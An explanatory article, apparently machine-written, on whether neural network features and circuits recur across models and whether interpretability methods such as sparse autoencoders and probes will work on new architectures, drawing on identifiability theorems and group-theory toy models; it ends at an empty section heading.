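# Universality of neural network features and circuits as evidence that interpretability methods will work on new architectures

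## Features, circuits and the claim that they recur

Universality is the claim that neural networks trained separately develop similar internal parts. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by taking apart the computation inside it. This work is slow, but if the same parts turn up in other networks, researchers can reuse what they learned from the first. Otherwise, their findings describe only one network, which its developer may soon retire.

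Researchers developed interpretability methods on a handful of architectures, and later AI systems may use different ones. The recurrence of features and circuits across existing networks seems like a reason to expect the methods to work on new architectures too. How strong a reason it is depends on how much those networks differ and why the features and circuits recur.

### The parts of a network

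A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Most layers contain neurons, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function σ. The result, σ(w·x + b), is the neuron's activation on that input. A common σ, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. Designers choose the architecture, meaning the layers and how they pass information. Training then sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples to reduce the error. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, it takes research to find out what they do.

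Four architectures matter here:

- A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small patterns of weights across the picture and so looks for the same thing at every position.
- A transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw information directly from other tokens.
- A state-space model, such as Mamba, reads a sequence in order and carries forward a state of fixed size instead of looking back at all earlier tokens.
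- A diffusion language model produces text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, not strictly from left to right. Its layers can be those of an ordinary transformer; the difference lies in what it trains to do.

A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have written so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Two kinds of component use this channel. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head determines which earlier tokens information is copied from and what is copied. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons,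 then process each position separately.

The architecture doesn't single out any axis of the residual stream, which has large consequences for interpretability. If you rotate the whole stream and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network behaves exactly as before, even though all its directions in the stream have changed. This freedom disappears inside an MLP block because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning.

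A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the last definition, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. That definition also assumes some universality, since "reliably" has to mean across more than one network. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also requires causal evidence. The direction should predict that a concept is present, and changing the direction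 should change the behaviour tied to that concept.

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. In one, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining input from window and wheel detectors in earlier layers. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so the algorithm can be read from the weights. Language models also have circuits, such as the one for induction, in which one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed.

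### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

One layer after building a clean car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elsewhere in the same network, a single neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models mix features even more. In a small one studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

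The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, but the features then interfere somewhat, so that when one is active, others appear faintly active too.

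Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. It has to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When all five features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent absence, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can store more features when they are rare because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere, and the ReLU filters out much of the faint noise that remains.

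Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

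The usual tool for getting past polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep the squared reconstruction error small, while a penalty on the fᵢ pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Each direction, together with its activations, is an SAE feature. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, most of which they found far easier to interpret than the neurons.

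### The universality claim and what hung on it

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third is the universality claim. They called their evidence for it anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that had appeared in several image networks of different design. They also set a standard that much later work does not meet. A convincing demonstration would characterise the features themselves and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. Correlation is not enough because different features can be highly correlated, as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be.

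"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes how universality would affect interpretability research. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it when studying a new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year. The paper also allows for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned afresh. It compares this to biology. If each species had cells with entirely different organelles, researchers probably wouldn't study cells in general.

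Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if universality is false, the field should move away from small models and build scalable, automated techniques that can interpret the important models directly. This advice assumes that a technique can work on a network whose features and circuits are new. That may well be true, and if it is, the failure of universality would rule out a periodic table of features but would not stop interpretability methods from working on new networks.

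### What it means for two networks to agree

Whether features and circuits recur across networks depends on what counts as "the same". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels at which networks can match.

| Level | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Behaviour: the same output for the same input | Two language models predict the same next token |
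| Algorithmic | The steps that produce the output | Two transformers sort strings by the same procedure |
| Representational | The information held inside | Both networks represent a token's position in the text |
| Implementation | Specialised components | Both networks contain a neuron for French text |

Two networks can agree at one level and differ at the next. Both may sort every string correctly, while one compares neighbouring letters and the other counts how often each letter occurs. Both may represent a token's position, one in a single neuron and the other across hundreds. Interpretability methods also differ in how much agreement they need. A classifier trained to read position from the activations requires only that the information be accessible there, while a catalogue of known neurons requires that the same neurons recur.

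*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in different models might correspond: they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. Circuits can match in some of these ways but not others, so there is often no single answer to whether a circuit recurs.

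A coarser distinction, between strong and weak universality, has become standard. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they draw on the same family of solutions, but which of these a given network learns depends on chance during training. Chughtai and colleagues introduced the distinction, and their experiments supported the weak form and were evidence against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses nearly the same wording. Barez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, applying weak universality to algorithms and strong universality to the representations that encode them. On either definition, if only the weak form holds, a researcher who completely understands one network knows the range of things to look for in another, but still has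 to examine it.

### What can differ between the networks

Recurrence means little until one knows what varied. Trott describes a trained model by its architecture, its initial parameters and its data. Adding the training objective, and separating size from the rest of the architecture, gives five kinds of change, in rough order from small to large:

1. The seed, which is the random starting point of the training run.
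2. The size of the network, in layers and in width.
3. The training data: another sample of similar text, another language, photographs of places in place of photographs of objects.
4. The part that moves information between tokens, as when a state-space layer replaces attention.
5. The training objective, such as filling in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.

The order is a judgement. A hundredfold change in size may matter more than a switch from one web crawl to another, but it surely matters less than a switch from English to protein sequences. There is no dispute that a new seed belongs at the bottom of the scale. Gurnee and colleagues assume it is the smallest change, and Bricken and colleagues call agreement across seeds alone the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

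Even a modest change to the attention mechanism can affect a model's circuits. Grouped-query attention, which is commonly used to save memory, has several heads share the keys and values that each head computes separately in ordinary multi-head attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits for three tasks in language models of six sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads with grouped-query attention but spread over tens to hundreds with multi-head attention. The type of attention predicted how concentrated a circuit was better than model size did. Six sizes is a small sample, and released models that differ in attention usually differ in training data too, so the cause is not established. Both designs are also transformers, and replacing attention altogether is a much bigger change.

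### From recurrence to a working method

The argument from universality to future architectures is seldom written out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers found the same structure, a feature or a circuit, in several networks.
2. It recurred because the task or the data called for it, and not because the networks shared a design or because the measuring tool imposed it.
3. The next architecture will face the same task and similar data, so the structure will form there as well.
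4. It will form in a shape and a place that the existing method can read.
5. Therefore the method will give correct and useful results on the next architecture.

Most of the published evidence concerns step 1, but the argument can fail at the later steps. Bricken and colleagues address the measuring tool in step 2. They say that finding the same SAE features in two models suggests that the features are not artefacts of the SAE, or at least that the SAE produces any such artefacts consistently. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but even if a structure recurs faithfully, a method can miss it when applied to the wrong kind of component.

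An interpretability method can also work on a new architecture when universality fails. An SAE trained on that architecture might recover thousands of clean, useful features that no one has seen before. So universality is neither necessary nor sufficient for portability, the degree to which a method still gives correct and useful results on an architecture it was not developed on. At best, universality is evidence for portability.

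The term "interpretability results" can refer to findings, methods or fitted tools. A finding is a fact about one model. A method is a procedure that researchers can repeat on another model. A fitted tool is what a method produces for one model, such as a trained classifier or a labelled SAE dictionary.

Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives a good example of a finding that doesn't generalize. Suppose a researcher establishes that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a very small language model, track noun phrases. If the researcher retrains the model from another seed, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to track them, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

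Methods travel better. To find heads that attend to the preceding token, Trott averaged, over all the tokens in a sentence, the share of attention that each token gives to the one just before it:

R = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ A(i, i−1)

Here n is the number of tokens, A(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor, and the sum starts at the second token. The same formula worked for nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, previous-token heads tended to emerge around the thousandth training step, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied much more than their timing. The method thus gave results in 36 networks even though the heads were not in consistent locations. However, it requires an attention pattern A, which a pure state-space model lacks, so it cannot be applied to one unless somebody constructs a substitute.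 An SAE needs only a vector of activations and some reason to think that sparse directions describe it well.

Tools fitted to a particular model are the most fragile. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, note that researchers usually build these tools for one model at a time. They might use labelled examples to find the direction in a model's residual stream that governs whether it refuses a request. Such a direction is useless if simply copied into another model, because the second model's residual stream may be rotated relative to the first's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that two copies of the same small transformer, trained from different seeds, learn features that match only after a rotation. A tool can therefore fail on a model where the method that produced it would succeed, and the remedy is to run the method again on that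 model. The main concern for new architectures is therefore whether the methods will still work.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates whether methods transfer from whether conclusions transfer, and treats both as open questions. It also points to a bias in the evidence, since the vast majority of the field's work had dealt with convolutional image networks and two types of transformer text model, BERT and GPT. A researcher who studies only transformers can't tell whether a finding applies to language models in general or only to transformers.

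Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found some neurons that recurred across them. One kind activates on medical text. Another kind switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text, where it has little to contribute. Judged by recurrence alone, the two kinds are equally universal. But suppose a model used a state-space layer instead of attention and was trained on the same text. It would still have to predict medical writing, so it would probably form something that detects it, though not necessarily in a single neuron. It could not form the switch, because it would have no attention heads. Comparing more seeds of GPT-2 would not reveal this difference, because they all share one architecture and so count as a single sample when the question is whether a structure survives a change of architecture.

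Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed to get a rough upper bound, since a kind of agreement that is rare across seeds should be rarer still under bigger changes. They found agreement in only 1 to 5 percent of neurons, which counts against any method that depends on recognising individual neurons. High agreement would not have been comparably strong evidence in favour, because agreement across seeds sets an upper limit on what to expect from a new architecture but not a lower one.

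Whether features and circuits will recur in new architectures depends on why they recur in current ones. Bereska and Gavves suggest two possible causes. Networks may have built-in biases that steer them towards certain solutions, or the world may be structured so that any capable learner would pick up certain abstractions. Recurrence that comes from a shared design should end when the design changes, but recurrence that comes from the world reaches networks through their data, so it should continue in new architectures as long as they learn from similar data.

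Some parts of a network's design are more widely shared than others, however. Only some architectures have attention heads, but almost every serious candidate for a new architecture consists largely of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear functions in between. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is why features tend to be directions, since a single layer can write a direction, and the next can read it, in one step. If they are right, networks store features as directions because of their design, but would still do so if attention were replaced. Methods that rely on those directions, such as the SAE, would then be more likely to work on new architectures than methods that rely on heads.

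Separating these causes requires comparing networks that differ in only one respect. *What, Where, and How* (2026) partly did this by comparing two models of computer code across two languages. The same concepts had dedicated circuits in both models, but the models differed in where the processing happened and how the circuits built up over the layers. This is what we would expect if the task determines which concepts get circuits and the model determines how those circuits are arranged. But the two models were trained separately and may have differed in corpus, architecture and starting point all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the circuits to differ.

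## Mathematical reasons to expect convergence, and their limits

A proof of convergence could in principle cover every network that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has designed yet, whereas experiments can compare only networks that already exist. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models converge on a shared model of reality, rests mainly on measurements. Mathematicians have proved narrower results, mostly about identifiability, which is how far a model's behaviour determines what is inside it.

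### Identical predictions and the final layer

Most classifiers and language models end the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers. It also holds a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and it converts the inner products into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all outputs y′

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give identical predictions, and the outputs are varied enough, their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof takes four steps. The two models are written (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂).

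1. Pick two outputs, a and b, and divide p(a|x) by p(b|x). The sum in the denominator cancels. Because the models agree on every probability, they agree on this ratio.
2. Take logarithms: (g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x).
3. Do this for M different pairs of outputs and stack the difference vectors as the columns of two M × M matrices, L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ.

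The matrix A depends only on output vectors, so the same A works for every input. Any property that a researcher can read as a direction in one model is therefore also a direction in the other.

Variety matters in step 4 because the matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough, but a ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional final layer has too few outputs.

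Trained models never agree perfectly, but they do show a tendency to converge. When Roeder and colleagues trained image models on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the final representations came closer to linear equivalence as the data and the number of hidden units grew. Across four sizes of GPT-2, representations from the last layer matched much better than those from three earlier layers.

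A more recent measurement found low similarity between the later layers of different models, but this does not contradict the theorem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models in pairs using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Earlier layers scored 0.875 and later layers 0.274. CKA disregards only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, whereas the theorem allows any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions far more than others. Two representations can therefore be linearly equivalent and still get a low CKA score. The models also had different vocabularies and gave different answers, so the theorem's premise did not hold.

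### A rotation that leaves no neuron in place

Linear equivalence says little about individual neurons. Suppose a network has a hidden layer of two neurons. The first, u, is 1 when a text is medical and 0 otherwise, and the second, v, does the same for French. Another network holds the same two numbers rotated by 45 degrees:

n₁ = (u − v)/√2,  n₂ = (u + v)/√2

| Text | First network (u, v) | Second network (n₁, n₂) |
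|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Medical only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| French only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The rotation loses no information, since (n₁ + n₂)/√2 gives back u and (n₂ − n₁)/√2 gives back v. If the next layer's weights reverse the rotation, the two networks produce identical outputs, yet the second network has no medical neuron and no French neuron. If the two properties are independent and each is present in half of all texts, every neuron in one network correlates with every neuron in the other at either 0.71 or −0.71, so there is no good way to pair them up. A new linear probe trained on the second network would detect either property. But the old probe for medical text reads only the first neuron, so if it were reused on the second network, it would output 0 for a French medical article.

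The example depends on the layer being linear. If the second network applied a ReLU, the −0.71 would become 0, and the formula for u would give 0.5 on a French text with no medical content. So the non-linearity ties features at least loosely to neurons.

Real networks show both effects. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) aligned the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. Reordering the neurons left an average error of 0.219 of the representation's diameter. A rotation reduced the error to 0.150, and an unrestricted linear map reduced it only slightly further, to 0.131. Independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the activations are statistically independent, achieved about a quarter of the rotation's improvement without any information about how the two models corresponded.

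### Models that almost agree, and layers before the last

The linear identifiability theorem assumes exactly equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

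Their counterexample uses two models. The first gives each label a vector of length ρ pointing in its own direction and places each input's f(x) near the vector for its correct label. In the second, the labels have swapped places and the inputs have moved with them. As ρ grows, both models assign the correct label a probability closer to 1, so their predictions converge. But the vectors f(x) don't change with ρ, and for a suitable swap no linear map turns one model's arrangement into the other's. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their representations, after the best linear alignment, stayed at or below 0.001.

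KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each output by its probability, so disagreement about very unlikely outputs hardly counts. But step 2 of the proof uses log ratios, and the ratios for unlikely outputs matter as much as any others. Language models are exposed to this problem because usually only a few next tokens are plausible.

Something similar happens in practice, though the evidence is more limited. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer on CIFAR-10. In that layer, one model placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was above 1, so they performed about equally well while making different predictions. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room to represent ten classes. In a separate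 experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

The same paper defines a stricter distance between predictions, based on how log-probabilities vary, and proves that when this distance is small, the final representations must be similar. The guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. That threshold is about 0.00065 for a model with 768 dimensions, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

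Nielsen and colleagues left earlier layers as an open problem. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues have since proved a partial result. If the outputs are identifiable and the later layers barely distort distances, the earlier representation is fixed up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²). L measures the distortion and is zero when the later layers preserve distances exactly. Even a distortion of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.46. The condition is also hard to check in a large network, so the result makes convergence in the middle layers plausible but does not establish it for any particular language model.

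### The same function with almost any representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) challenges convergence in hidden layers more directly, using the simplest network with a hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x, which has no non-linearity. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. The rotation above is one choice of Q. Other choices stretch the hidden space, which changes which inputs have similar hidden representations. The hidden layer can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, if W₂ cancels them.

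Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that solves a task with the least possible error. There are so many that, on a task about items in a hierarchy, they could choose a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden representations but compute different functions if their later weights differ.

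This is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' result, because multiplying a hidden layer by Q is an invertible linear map, which linear identifiability permits. The freedom to carry irrelevant directions goes beyond such a map, but it needs room in the hidden layer that the outputs do not use. The variety condition in step 4 rules out such room in the final layer, but nothing rules it out in earlier layers.

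Braun and colleagues tested which pressures could make trained networks resemble each other when so many solutions exist. Robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice enough, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. The solutions most robust to weight noise have the smallest hidden activations and output weights, and in these the training data fully determine how similar the hidden representations of any two inputs are. Minimising the total size of the weights also fixes these similarities, but generally to different values. Two networks trained under different pressures can therefore compute the same function but represent inputs differently, even if each pressure allows only one set of similarities.

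Non-linear networks can also have different hidden activations while giving the same classifications. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its classification of any training image. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a solution because gradient descent tends to favour small weights, and common penalties on weight size push the same way. Convergence in hidden layers therefore depends partly on how people train networks, and a new architecture would show it only if its training applied similar pressure.

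### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can remove the freedom to rotate. In the two-neuron example, a text that is only medical activates one neuron in the first network and two in the second. If few texts have both properties, the first network's axes describe the data with fewer nonzero values. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Suppose each activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most k of m directions. The spark condition requires that no two different weighted sums of k directions give the same vector, or equivalently, that any 2k directions are linearly independent. The data must also contain enough examples of enough different combinations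 of directions.

The case k = 1, where each data point is a multiple of one dictionary direction, shows why this works. If a second dictionary also represents each point with one direction, each original direction must be a multiple of some direction in the second dictionary. Two original directions cannot be multiples of the same direction, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So the directions in the two dictionaries match one to one.

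For larger k, the proof is harder and the data requirement looks impossible to meet. One version needs k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k directions. That is roughly 10⁹⁸ examples for 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, which are typical numbers for a small SAE. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that some or all of the directions can be recovered from noisy data with far fewer combinations, even when the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary.

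The spark condition is the most plausible one for real activations, since random directions in a space of sufficiently high dimension satisfy it almost surely. Exact sparsity is more doubtful. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) built an SAE with an unusually powerful encoder and tested it on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions with 40 active at a time. The squared reconstruction error was only 0.001, and separate training runs found nearly identical dictionaries (average cosine similarity 0.999). On Pythia-160M activations, with the same dimensions and settings, the error was 0.148 and the similarity 0.797. Nelson and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the difficulty of training this encoder. The size of the error also suggests that Pythia's activations are not exact sums of 40 directions from a dictionary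 of that size, although a larger dictionary might describe them better.

The need for features to occur in varied combinations is another limit. No method can separate two features that always occur together, and many features in language are nested. For example, a text about jazz is always a text about music. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if nested features are common enough, a good enough dictionary still recovers which inputs activate each one, although the directions are no longer unique. For features that occur in all combinations, it proves a stronger form of uniqueness: no other exact dictionary can use fewer active directions per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

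Their theory also predicts that a small SAE will recover the most common features and that larger ones will keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components, a standard method that does not use sparsity. The threshold for a match was lenient, allowing directions up to about 45 degrees apart. Still, one would expect these results if real activations roughly met the theory's conditions, more so for common features than for rare ones.

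Even if a unique dictionary exists, an SAE may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input contains a single feature. This may help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds on the same model learn partly different features.

### Symmetry and Fourier features

The results discussed so far concern whether two representations match. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives the form the weights must take in networks whose output does not change when a group of symmetries acts on the input. A group is a set of reversible transformations in which applying one after another always gives a transformation that is also in the set. The rotations of a ring of d points are an example.

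Take a single neuron that reads a signal x on such a ring and computes σ(w·x). Suppose that its output stays the same however far the signal rotates. Rotating the signal one way has the same effect as rotating the weights the other way, so the rotated weights must compute the same function as the originals. Marchetti and colleagues consider neurons with complex-valued weights, in which two weight vectors of equal length compute the same function only if they differ by a phase, a complex number c of size 1. One step around the ring therefore multiplies every weight by c. After d steps the weights are back where they began, so cᵈ = 1. The only weights that behave this way are pure waves:

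w(j) = w(0)·exp(2πikj/d), for some whole number k

These are the components of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. The full theorem extends this to any finite group, including groups where the order of transformations matters, with matrices replacing single complex numbers. A related theorem shows that approximate invariance is enough to recover the group's structure from the weights.

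The symmetry forces each neuron to be a wave but does not determine its frequency k. All the frequencies are guaranteed to appear only if there are enough neurons and their weights are mutually orthogonal. Two smaller networks trained from different seeds could learn different frequencies, which would be what Chughtai and colleagues call weak universality.

Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theorem. Nearly all networks in use have real weights, for which the only phases are 1 and −1, so the argument would allow a single neuron only a constant or an alternating pattern. For deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer, and nobody knows whether attention fits the framework. The theorem also doesn't cover waves confined to a small patch of the image, which vision models learn in their early layers, so it excludes the best-known examples of universality even though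 it comes closest to explaining them. It also relies on exact finite symmetries, which are much easier to find in modular arithmetic than in English.

### What a change of architecture would affect

Linear identifiability barely depends on architecture, because the proof treats f as a black box. Roeder and colleagues apply the result to transformers and to LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and it also covers state-space models with the usual output layer. However, the models being compared must have the same prediction problem. A diffusion language model has a suitable output layer, but it predicts masked tokens from the text on both sides, so its probabilities are not comparable with those of a left-to-right model. The theorem can therefore relate two diffusion models, but not a diffusion model and GPT-2.

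The sparse-dictionary theorems don't depend on what kind of network produced the vectors, so they can be combined with linear identifiability. Suppose that one model's final vectors are sparse sums from a unique dictionary. By linear identifiability, a second model that makes identical predictions has the same final vectors up to an invertible linear map. Applying that map to each dictionary direction gives a dictionary for the second model, with the same features active on the same inputs. The map preserves the spark condition, so this dictionary is also unique. Under ideal conditions, a transformer and a state-space model would therefore share their final-layer features one for one. This is the strongest theoretical case for universality across architectures, but it requires identical predictions and exact sparsity, and it covers only the final layer.

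The other results depend more on the network's design. A hidden layer's non-linearity determines which changes it can absorb: any Q if the layer is linear, but mainly reordering, rescaling and duplicating neurons if it uses ReLU. The Fourier theorem depends on the form of the first layer.

None of these theorems constrains circuits. Two networks can compute the same f(x) in different ways, one with attention heads and the other with state-space layers. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect that probes and SAEs will work on the final layers of a new architecture, but no reason to expect that searching for particular heads will work.

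## Small networks trained on group operations

It is hard to tell whether two networks have learned the same thing without knowing the possible solutions. For tasks from group theory, mathematicians have already listed the building blocks from which a network could construct a solution, so researchers can train many small networks on one task and check which building blocks each uses. Researchers still disagree about what these networks do.

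### Permutations and their representations

The 120 ways to reorder five objects, called permutations, form a group known as S5. A network trained on S5 receives two permutations, a and b, as arbitrary labels and must output the label of their product ab, which here means applying b first, then a. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on 40 percent of the 14,400 possible pairs and tested them on the rest, so a network that only memorised its training pairs would fail the test.

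A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the elements, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Any permutation can be built by swapping two objects at a time, and for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Composing two odd permutations gives an even one, which matches (−1)(−1) = 1.

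Sixty permutations share each sign, so the sign alone cannot identify the answer. The standard representation can, because it gives every permutation a different 4 × 4 matrix. It comes from writing each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction reduces the five dimensions to four.

Some representations are irreducible, meaning that they do not split into smaller ones. S5 has seven: the trivial one (which assigns 1 to every element), the sign, the standard, the standard multiplied by the sign, two with five dimensions and one with six. All other representations are combinations of these seven, so researchers have a complete list of candidate features.

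### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve the task in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. Choose the c with the largest trace.

The product in step 3 equals ρ(abc⁻¹). If c is the right answer, this is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace any matrix in the representation can have.

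Step 2 is the difficult one, because a layer of neurons can add its inputs and apply a ReLU but cannot multiply them directly. For the sign representation, four neurons are enough. Write s(a) and s(b) for the two signs:

ReLU(s(a) + s(b)) + ReLU(−s(a) − s(b)) − ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) − ReLU(s(b) − s(a)) = 2·s(a)·s(b)

If both permutations are odd, the second term is 2 and the others are 0. If only one is odd, one of the subtracted terms is 2, so the total is −2. The output weights multiply this total by the sign of c, which raises the scores of the 60 answers with the right sign and lowers the other 60.

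The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely had 128 hidden neurons, of which seven handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and two never fired. Replacing the network's output scores with the best combination of the two representations' traces cut the test loss by 70 percent, so the proposed algorithm performed better than the network itself. Deleting the standard representation's part of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

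### One family of solutions, with members chosen by chance

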